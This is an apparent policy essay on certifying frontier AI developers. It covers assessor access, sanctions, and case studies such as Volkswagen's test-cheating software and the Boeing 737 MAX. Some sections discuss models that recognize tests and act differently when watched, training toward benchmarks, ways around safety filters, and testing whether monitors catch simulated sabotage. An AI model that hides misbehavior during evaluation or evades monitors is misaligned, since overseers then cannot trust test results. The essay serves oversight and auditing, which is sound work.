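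A badge could also adapt the 14-day rule from Cyber Essentials, requiring a developer to block any credible, newly reported way around its weapons safeguards within a set number of days or switch off the affected feature. Like the original rule, this would cover methods that nobody had thought of when the criteria were published. An assessor would need only the dates of each report and fix, plus some tests to confirm that the fixes worked.

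Confirming a fix is harder in AI, though. A programmer who repairs a software flaw can usually identify the lines that caused it. But after a developer trains a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request, the model may still comply when the request is worded slightly differently, or may behave differently on something unrelated. Pre-approved patching should therefore cover fewer kinds of changes for AI than for smart cards. Changes to a filter outside the model might qualify, while further training of the model would require the certifier to repeat its main tests.

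Cybersecurity also has public catalogs of known flaws, with standard names and severity scores, so a certifier can look up what has changed since its last visit. AI certifiers would need a similar catalog of ways to defeat safeguards, with the most dangerous details withheld from the public. Insurers can also help keep criteria current. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers about their security with their later claims, and found that companies that systematically tightened their computer settings were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Those companies may have differed in other ways, but standards writers can still use this kind of analysis to identify questions that are no longer worth asking.

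Before setting a renewal period, a government could measure how quickly AI certificates become inaccurate. Each month, testers would try the newest attack methods on every certified model, including those the developer had not changed. If about one model in 20 newly failed each month, the earlier table suggests that an annual badge would be wrong a quarter of the time. If unchanged models failed as often as updated ones, re-certifying only after updates would miss many of the failures, and the certifier would have to keep testing between updates.

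## Whether an AI developer's safety can be measured without being gamed

Renewing a certificate frequently helps only if the certifier's tests measure safety. How hard that is depends on whether the certifier attests that a company followed its safety framework, that the framework is adequate, or that a particular model is safe. In late 2026, a good certifier could often attest to compliance but could offer only an informed opinion on adequacy. It could not honestly call a frontier model safe without listing the tests that supported the claim.

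### What the certifier would need to see

To attest that Larkspur, the imaginary developer, followed its framework, a certifier needs its test records, its release decisions and time with the staff who made those decisions. Larkspur could provide all of this now. The main obstacle is vague wording in the framework. Brundage and colleagues think outside assessors verify few company claims partly because few are specific enough to verify.

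Even a specific promise can take judgment to check. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had made an estimate would have missed how close the call was.

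To judge whether a framework is adequate, a certifier needs a detailed account of how a model could cause serious harm, evidence that the safeguards would prevent it, and a limit on how much risk may remain. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators usually don't publish such accounts, and that organizations disagree about the limits. A government could set the limit, as ARI wants, but someone would still have to judge the evidence.

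A certifier need not run the safety tests itself. Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence and doubts that one organization should do both. People who are good at breaking into a company's computers may have no special skill at weighing the result against everything else known about the company. A certifier could therefore buy tests from several specialists and concentrate on judging the evidence as a whole.

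Certifying that a model is safe is harder still, because the certifier would have to predict how it will behave with millions of users in situations nobody has tried. Tests can show that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst result, but they can't rule out something worse. It is easier to establish that a model cannot do something than that it will not. If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards and it still can't help them make a weapon, the quality of the safeguards hardly matters. But this argument is ceasing to hold for frontier models as they become more capable, so certifiers have to rely on the safeguards and on how the model behaves.

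### What outside assessors could see in 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators in January had the same access as ordinary customers. Those who got a model early usually had it for days or weeks. They rarely saw a model's written reasoning, and they had a fraction of the staff and computing power of the company's own safety teams. Contracts were confidential, and some companies did not name their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

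Several of these gaps narrowed during the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the agents the companies used themselves, not only the products they sold. By autumn, METR had also worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to the pilots with embedded assessors.

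| | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly the public product | Raw reasoning from internal models at four companies; internal data and staff at Anthropic |
| Rigor | Usually days or weeks of work | Eleven weeks at Anthropic; a four-month assessment planned at OpenAI |
| Scope | Mostly the abilities of single models | Also internal agents, training runs and the companies' own tests |
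| Independence | Access at the company's discretion, on confidential terms | Access still at the company's discretion, but with more terms public |

Assessors' independence has improved least. In June OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, which they based on one internal document. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Companies may also want to buy their assessors. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

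Even deep access to a developer can leave an evaluator with much uncertainty. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster the company was improving its models than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR conducted about fifteen staff interviews, reviewed internal data, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's best estimate was twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Different ways of analyzing the main index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

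Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A badge would leave out the table and the range. Safety is also probably harder to quantify than the speed of progress.

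### A prototype tested on two ordinary systems

A certifier also needs a procedure that different assessors can follow. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built one in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* and tried it on two real systems. An assessor first identifies the people responsible for an AI system, from executives to the employees who use it, and interviews them about every stage from the idea to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects data, code and test results. A grid describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading," for both the process and its outcomes at each stage.

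The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. This would be a useful rule for a badge, because a developer could not benefit from hiding its weak points. But Buck notes that when the rating site AI Lab Watch marked Google down for disclosing little about its security, some Google DeepMind employees thought the rating less credible. Keeping "could not assess" separate from "failed," as Kim and colleagues do, avoids some of this loss of credibility.

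The first trial was on a tool for labeling business documents at a large private company, which had already shut the project down. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that executives had pushed for the tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The developers hadn't consulted the intended users enough, and one participant described "building something that no one was asking for."

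The second trial covered a system for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. One of the seven people interviewed, who used the system, said there was no way to find out how it affected people seeking housing. Staff turnover had also left gaps in people's memory of earlier decisions. A certifier that starts work only after a product is finished will often have the same trouble.

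Kim and colleagues then interviewed six experts who worked in finance, the car industry and a nonprofit. The experts generally found the procedure clear and thorough. But one could not "fathom" any organization they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment, and another thought the procedure less applicable to general-purpose AI.

These trials are better evidence for the interviews than for the rest of the procedure. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they never tested the half of the method that checks outcomes. They also applied their own procedure and revised it between the two trials, so nobody knows whether two independent teams would give the same system the same grade. Neither system was a frontier model. Some of the funding came from a university center sponsored by PwC, one of the accounting firms that could sell such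 assessments.

### How a company could pass without being safe

The easiest way to pass a compliance audit is to promise very little, as Larkspur did when it set its threshold for cyberattacks too high. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. Government minimum requirements would help, as would requiring the badge to show which version of its framework the company followed.

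A company can also loosen its safety criteria shortly before an audit. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and may have had good reasons for it, but an auditor the next month would have checked the company against an easier standard. To discourage this, a certifier could hold a developer to the stricter of its current framework and the one it had six months earlier, unless the certifier had approved the change.

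Training toward the test is harder to detect. If Larkspur knows the 500 questions in a test for biological risks, it can train its model to refuse those questions and fix little else. A company can also train on test questions by accident, because they circulate online and end up in training data. The assessment itself can give the company access to the questions, since they pass through its computers. Companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's data, according to Brundage and colleagues.

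Finally, customers may not be using the model that the certifier tested. Evaluators have had models change in the middle of an assessment, and some providers switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers are busy. The reasons are usually innocent, but the test result may no longer apply. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received the final launch candidates as well as earlier versions. That is good practice, but a launch candidate can still change before or after launch.

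### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to cheat a test. From 2009, the company sold them in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. Laboratories ran the cars on rollers at a published pattern of speeds, so the wheels turned while the steering wheel barely moved. The software ran the pollution controls fully under these conditions and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

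The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and engineers at West Virginia University exposed this without looking for fraud. The council had paid the engineers to measure emissions from diesel cars in the United States during ordinary driving. In 2013 they tested three cars on public roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. Both Volkswagens passed in the California regulator's laboratory.

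After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested the updated cars and found that many still polluted too much on the road. When the engineers repeated one part of the laboratory test, emissions rose as the test went on. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against supervisors' instructions, told the regulator about the software used to cheat the test. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception in September, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

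The first discovery of Volkswagen's cheating took only three cars and some instruments, because anyone can drive a car on a public road. An outsider can also open an account and question an AI model, but cannot watch what it does for other customers or inside the company, so the closest equivalent of a road test needs the developer's records. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the cheating software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. An AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and inspecting the code would not reveal this.

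### Models that recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary conversations and long programming tasks. They asked each model, in several ways, which kind it was reading.

Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that for a randomly chosen test and real record, it will rate the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The newest models that Li and colleagues tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. All three companies have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

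The study measured only whether models could recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act on it. Its real records came from public sources that may not resemble any company's traffic, and it assumed that the models answered honestly. The choice of questions changed some models' scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. These numbers are a reason to be cautious about test results in general, but they don't measure how often any model misbehaves.

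Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models' safety-related behavior changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognizing tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 finding by the nonprofit Transluce that models act differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models that thought they were talking to an AI company's employees tended to answer more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

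A certifier cannot always make up for this by running more tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it never recognizes one, 300 clean results suggest that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, only about 60 of those results are informative, and the certifier needs 1,500 for the same confidence. If it recognizes 95 percent, the certifier needs 6,000, and if it recognizes every test, no number is enough. This is the worst case, since real models do fail many tests they probably recognize, but a certifier would have to show that it did not apply.

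### Defenses, and which ones assessors have tried

Realistic tests are the most direct response to gaming. OpenAI replays past customer conversations with a new model, using privacy protections, and examines the new model's replies. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this improved its predictions of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognize that they were being evaluated. The method also exposed one form of cheating before launch. But OpenAI designed and ran it, so for a certificate, an outside assessor would need to choose the conversations and judge the replies.

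A certifier can also publish what its questions measure while keeping the exact questions secret. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute already withhold parts of their tests for dangerous abilities, according to Buck's classification. But a question is no longer secret once the developer's servers have processed it, so the certifier would need to use each question only once or run the model in a secure environment that the developer cannot monitor. If a model did much better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the certifier would have reason to suspect that it was trained toward the test.

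The rules for certifying foreign food plants require unannounced inspections, but none of the published arrangements with frontier AI developers appears to include them. Outsiders can test a public model without notice by using an ordinary account. Brundage and colleagues point out that some safeguards can only be tested fairly this way, because a company may treat a known evaluator's account differently. Researchers who do this may break the company's terms of use, so they need legal protection. An assessor embedded in the company could ask, on a randomly chosen day, for the records of whatever is being trained.

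Assessors have made more use of staff interviews. The January paper reports only one known interview in earlier frontier assessments, while METR held about fifteen at Anthropic. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than documents, and that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects against errors and gossip, but an employee's warning about something that left no record might never reach the public.

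California's frontier safety law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Certifiers could add their own confidential reporting line and ask every departing member of the safety staff whether the company had skipped a test. There appears to be no public case yet of a whistleblower's report changing an AI certificate or audit, so the value of these channels for certification is still a guess based on other industries.

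A certifier can check that the deployed model is the tested one by sending both the same questions and comparing the patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues mention an early effort of this kind, stampr-AI, which monitors public models for changes. It can show customers that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's work when it shows no sign of detecting that it is being watched. Steinhardt is less convinced, because sampling shows what has already gone wrong but does not help anticipate new problems. A certifier could use samples to correct its predictions and still rely on tests for dangers that have not yet occurred.

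Another approach is to test the company's monitoring rather than the model's behavior. Testers assume that the model might try to do damage, imitate such an attempt, and see whether the monitoring catches it. METR has done an exercise of this kind with OpenAI, and a METR researcher has tested Anthropic's monitors. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 realistic attempts, that result does not depend on the model's honesty during a test, but it does depend on the testers being as inventive as the model.

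### Results that would justify a certificate of adequacy

A certifier could earn the right to call safeguards adequate by correctly predicting how often they will fail. Suppose that before Larkspur releases a model, the certifier uses secret tests to predict that the model's safeguards against malware will fail on 10 to 20 of every 10,000 malicious requests. Over the three months after release, a different team examines a random sample of the requests the model receives to find the true rate. If it is 14, the certifier's method worked, but if it is 90, either the tests were too easy or the model behaved differently in them.

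One correct prediction could be luck, and even ten in a row would be consistent with a method that is right only about three-quarters of the time. Thirty in a row would make it likely that the method is right at least nine times in ten. If six developers each released four models a year, a certifier that covered all of them could reach thirty in about 15 months, assuming the releases were different enough to count as separate trials. The government would still have to decide whether 14 failures in 10,000 is acceptable.

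The judgment also has to be repeatable. Two teams given the same evidence and working independently should usually reach the same verdict on the same safeguards. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such verdicts for a frontier developer. The comparison would cost far less than the assessments themselves, and if the companies agreed, the overseer could begin with the evidence that METR and the other embedded assessors have already collected.

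Malware, fraud and other harms happen often enough to build this kind of record, but no model has escaped its developer's control and caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases against which to check a prediction. For that risk, a certifier would have to rely on evidence that the model lacks the necessary abilities or that the monitors catch nearly every simulated attempt, including some devised by testers who have never worked with the company. Neither kind of evidence supports a general claim that the developer is safe, so a certificate of adequacy should name the risks it covers and list catastrophic loss of control as unassessed unless the certifier has that evidence.

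## Who checks the certifiers and how a certificate is taken away

Accurate tests don't protect anyone if the certifier hides a bad result, or if the authority that oversees the certifier learns of the result and does nothing. A common cause of both failures is capture, in which the certifier or authority comes to serve the interests of the companies it is supposed to check, usually without bribery.

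### How capture happens

Certifiers can win clients by being lenient. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. They have a reason to prefer a lenient one, because they have to pay for repairs if the car fails, while other people breathe most of the pollution. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analyzed about 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars.

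Staff may also hope to work for the companies they assess. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. But a 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal found that government securities lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The effect seems to depend on what the future employer wants. A developer might hire an evaluator for finding dangerous flaws or for being easy to deal with. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, though long ones would deter some of the few people qualified to do this work.

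An overseer without its own experts has to ask the company's engineers what a result means. It may gradually adopt their view of which risks matter, even if everyone is honest.

A company or certifier can become too important to punish. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer its prosecution in exchange for $456 million and other conditions. A conviction could have left large companies with three firms to choose from. Frontier AI has similarly few developers and even fewer organizations able to assess them.

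### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" worked for the company while acting on the agency's behalf. This saves public money and uses people who know the aircraft well.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

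*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that four authorized representatives knew the result of a 2012 simulator test. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the situation "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives told the FAA about the result.

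In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees worried that calling it new could lead to "a greater certification and training impact." In 2015 a question came up about whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS, and Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness. In the company's 2016 survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

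The FAA had problems of its own. Its managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on lightning protection for another airliner, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

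The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, calls the agency's behavior regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found many of the same weaknesses. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process also did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent. An auditor who checked only for compliance might therefore have found little wrong.

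The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing billions of dollars, but it was slower to punish the company for specific violations. Boeing had knowingly delivered planes on which a required alert, meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable for this. The FAA had already revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, a small Florida company that had rebuilt a sensor on the Lion Air plane. Xtra had its own violations going back to 2009, so the cases differ, but the FAA could close Xtra without disrupting air travel.

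In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf. Managers who interfere with those individuals' work can now be fined.

The FAA also took back Boeing's right to issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks doing the certification checks. Their findings were similar, so the agency restored Boeing's right in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Comparing results was a sensible way to decide, but Boeing's workers presumably knew whose turn it was, so surprise checks of planes that Boeing had already passed would have been better evidence.

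An understaffed AI certifier could easily end up relying on a developer's own safety team in the same way. If it does, the law should require those employees to report bad results directly to the certifier, and their managers should have no say in their pay for that work.

### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, manufacturers of riskier medical devices choose and pay the notified body that assesses them. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its products.

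PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British expert group later found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of long-term harm to health.

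TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that his staff hid evidence before the visits. PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, so an assessor who compared its invoices with its sales might have caught the fraud. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

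TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that the law did not require it to do more. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Under the ruling, national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

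Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body could be liable under German tort law and returned the case to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeals court upheld the finding of negligence, 11 years after the inspectors' discovery.

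The threat of a lawsuit does little to keep a certifier careful if the case takes 11 years. The law behind an AI badge could shorten such disputes by listing the certifier's minimum checks and stating who can sue if it skips them. The FRONTIER Act would instead make licensed verifiers almost immune from suits over catastrophes.

Under EU rules that took full effect in 2021, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of some products. Experts from the European Commission and other countries now join national authorities in assessing notified bodies, which makes it harder for a government to overlook problems at a local firm. But only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when the rules took effect, compared with roughly 80 a decade earlier. Manufacturers could not get assessments in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many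 existing devices to 2027 or 2028. An AI regulator that tightens its rules may also be left with too few certifiers.

### The Energy Star test

The Energy Star label tells American shoppers that a product uses relatively little energy. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test of whether the government checked applicants. Investigators invented four manufacturers that had only websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became official Energy Star partners within two weeks.

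The investigators then submitted 20 fake products. The program approved 15, rejected two and did not answer on the other three. The approved products included a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner that one fake company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The program approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Two of the fake manufacturers received orders from real businesses that had found them on the government's list.

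An automated system had processed the alarm clock's application. The energy figures were plausible, and officials said that probably nobody had read the description. Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification. Officials followed up on that requirement for a fan and a light bulb, and rejected both as a result. For the air cleaner, they accepted an email from the fake company saying that it met the required standard, so the requirement gave little protection because nobody confirmed that an outside test had taken place.

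Officials replied that they also relied on tests of products already on sale and on complaints from competitors. GAO did not test those controls, but one of them had recently worked. Complaints about LG's refrigerators eventually led the Department of Energy to order the company to remove the label from some models.

From 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required manufacturers to test products in recognized laboratories and have an accredited certifier review the results before using the label. Certifiers must also retest a sample of products every year. GAO later reported that some manufacturers were considering reducing their participation because of the cost, and recommended that the EPA assess whether companies needed an independent review of decisions that went against them.

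Investigators could test an accreditor by applying for a license as a made-up certifier, though they could not convincingly invent a frontier AI developer. If the accreditor licensed a certifier whose experts did not exist, the public would learn that its checks were superficial before a real developer relied on those checks.

### The ladder of sanctions

An overseer whose only penalty is revoking a certificate will often do nothing. It needs milder penalties for smaller violations and a credible threat of harsher ones if the violations continue.

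| Step | What happens to a certified developer | What happens to a certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | It fixes the problem by a set date and proves it | It repeats the faulty assessment under supervision |
| Public notice | A public register shows the violation and the deadline | The register shows which certificates are in doubt |
| Suspension | It cannot display the badge until it passes a new check | It cannot accept new clients |
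| Revocation | It loses the badge and has to apply again | It loses its accreditation, and its clients need another certifier |
| Fine | It pays more than it gained from the violation | It pays more than it earned from the faulty work |
| Liability | It compensates people who relied on its false claims | It compensates people harmed by its carelessness |

The overseer can add a fine to any of the other steps. Courts usually decide liability, and may do so long after the overseer has closed its case.

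A mild penalty can deter more than a severe one if developers think the overseer is more likely to use it. Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkspur, could save $50 million by skipping a test. Losing its badge would cost it $200 million, but it thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of that, so the expected cost is $20 million and skipping the test is worthwhile. A one-month suspension would cost only $80 million, but if Larkspur thinks it is 75 percent likely, the expected cost is $60 million, which is more than it would save by skipping the test.

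Companies also need a fair process, particularly when evaluators can reasonably disagree. An overseer could suspend a badge immediately on strong evidence and hold a hearing within a few weeks. It should not revoke the badge permanently until after the hearing.

### How often authorities revoke

No public figure appears to exist for how often national accreditation bodies withdraw a certifier's accreditation. Revocation seems to be rare in the other schemes that have available numbers. TRUSTe revoked two privacy seals in ten years, and OSHA let most member worksites keep their status after a death there.

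Authorities sometimes remove an overseer or auditor. In 2016 the US Department of Education stopped recognizing ACICS, an organization that accredited about 240 colleges. Two large for-profit chains it had accredited, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, had collapsed. A court ordered the department to reconsider, a new administration restored the recognition in 2018, and the department withdrew it for good in 2022. Colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor, which protected their students from a sudden loss of federal aid.

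The Securities and Exchange Commission acted faster against BF Borgers, an accounting firm it accused of massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. In May 2024 it permanently barred the firm from auditing public companies and fined it $12 million. Many clients needed a new auditor, but most were small companies and other firms could take them on. If the only organization able to assess biological risks were accused of similar fraud, a regulator would find it much harder to act.

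A low revocation rate could mean that violations are rare or that the overseer ignores them. To tell the difference, the public needs to know how many serious violations the overseer found and what it did about each.

### How trademark law protects a badge

A certification mark is a trademark that its owner lets others use if their products or services meet the owner's standard. If a company displays the mark without permission, the owner can sue to stop it and to recover damages or the company's profits. The penalties for deliberately using a counterfeit mark can reach $2 million for each type of product. In 2017 the safety-testing company UL won such a case against Space Chariot, which had falsely advertised hoverboards as UL-certified.

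Federal law also imposes duties on the owner. Anyone harmed by the mark can ask the government to cancel its registration if the owner:

- fails to control how others use it
- makes or sells the kind of product it certifies
- allows companies to use it for any purpose besides certification
- refuses to certify someone who meets the standard.

A mark's owner does not have to prevent every misuse. In 1990 a federal appeals court let UL keep its mark despite some misuse, because UL had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. But a government that knowingly let violators display an AI badge for years could risk losing its registration. A developer denied a badge for political reasons could also cite the rule against unfair refusals to challenge the decision.

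The license for the badge should specify how soon a suspended developer must remove it from its website, contracts and advertising. Trademark law would not stop the developer from truthfully saying it used to be certified. Trademark law also applies country by country, so the government would have to register the badge abroad to control its use there.

### A broken promise at Larkspur

Larkspur has promised to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In March it releases a model without doing so, and its certifier finds out in May. The certifier tells the accreditor the same day, posts a public notice, and gives Larkspur ten days to run the test with the certifier present.

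If the model passes and Larkspur made a scheduling mistake, a corrective plan and a small fine are probably enough. If the model fails, the badge should stay suspended until Larkspur adds safeguards and a different team confirms that they work. If managers knew about the missing test and told staff to hide it, the accreditor should revoke the badge, because the certifier can no longer trust the company's records. If the certifier knew in March but waited until May, it should face penalties too.

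Losing the badge might not hurt Larkspur much. If it earns $10 billion a year and 8 percent comes from customers that require a badge, $800 million is at stake. Many of those customers would need time to switch, so Larkspur would lose perhaps a quarter of that revenue, or $200 million, in the first year. If releasing the model early brought in an extra $300 million, Larkspur would still be $100 million ahead, and only a fine larger than that would make the early release unprofitable. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the violation would have to last more than 100 days to incur such a fine.

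Government customers could penalize Larkspur further by refusing to buy its models, but they might depend on them too much to do so. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained confidential Lockheed Martin documents while the two companies were competing to launch satellites. The Air Force also moved about $1 billion worth of launches to Lockheed Martin. But it granted exceptions when it needed Boeing's rockets, and lifted the suspension after 20 months.

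That case suggests that agencies will punish an important supplier if they have an alternative. Agencies that use AI for essential work should therefore keep a second developer's model ready and regularly test that they can switch to it. When a developer loses its badge, they could stop new purchases at once and phase out existing uses over several months. An office that does not use the models should decide whether to revoke the badge, because the agency that would suffer most from switching will usually find a reason to wait.

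### What current proposals would do

The FRONTIER Act has no badge for developers, so the government would have nothing to revoke. Large developers would have to register, but the bill does not appear to let officials cancel a registration because a developer broke its safety commitments. Officials would instead have to rely on fines, court orders and emergency orders.

The bill is much stricter with IVOs, the verifiers it would license. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license after finding that it had:

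- submitted a materially misleading plan or seriously departed from it
- lost its independence from the AI industry
- verified models that did not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level
- fallen so far behind the technology that its methods were obsolete
- failed to meet its other duties under the law.

An IVO could keep its license after a model proved unsafe if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would encourage IVOs to put their warnings in writing, although some might protect themselves by burying important warnings among dozens of minor ones.

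Revocation would be mandatory once the under secretary made the required finding, but the under secretary would decide whether to make it. If only two IVOs existed, an official might avoid looking too closely at either. The bill also does not appear to give a developer extra time to find a replacement if its IVO loses its license. A grace period like the one for ACICS's colleges would make it easier to revoke a license when necessary.

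The bill would require rules on disclosing IVOs' funding and checking the independence of their staff. The person who leads each assessment would have to sign a statement that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The bill sets no cooling-off period, so the under secretary should add one. The under secretary could also order a repeat assessment by a different assessor, which would help detect lenient IVOs.

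The bill would also limit political pressure on developers. A president who wanted to restrict a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk could do so only through the bill's emergency orders, and a developer could challenge any other method in court. But an administration might get around this by giving a different reason for the restriction.

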